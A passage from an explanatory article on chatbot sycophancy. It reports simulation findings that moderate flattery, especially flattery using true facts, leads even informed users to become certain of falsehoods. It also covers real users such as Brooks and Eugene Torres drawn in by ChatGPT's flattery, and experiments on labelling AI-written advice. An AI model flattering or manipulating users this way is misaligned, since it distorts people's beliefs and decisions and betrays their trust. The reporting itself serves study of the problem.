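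The remaining risk was highest when the chatbot flattered moderately often. At 10% to 50% of rounds, informed users still became certain of the falsehood more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above that, the flattery was so obvious that they stopped trusting the chatbot. A chatbot that flattered using only true facts was harder to detect, and misled informed users more often than one that made facts up. Chandra and colleagues add that even small risks matter when so many people use chatbots, quoting OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

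Real people may be much worse at this than the ideal user. Brooks began to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him but kept going. So did Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. In user studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed a chatbot flattering them trusted it less, while others accepted the flattery or even liked it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people responded well to a computer's flattery even when they recognised it was insincere.

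Telling people that advice comes from an AI doesn't seem to help either. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues labelled the source of the reply. Participants trusted it less when they thought an AI had written it, but flattery affected their judgement of the dispute about as much either way. They weren't warned that the reply was likely to take their side, so a more specific label might work better. Cheng and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from misinformation research, where people practise recognising a manipulative technique before they meet it.

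A warning that chatbots flatter also leaves out how much to discount the praise. The ideal user in the simulation knew exactly how the chatbot chose its flattering replies and could estimate how often it flattered. The LessWrong commenter had only a list of warning signs and, although it closely matched their project, still found a reason to think it was meant for other people.
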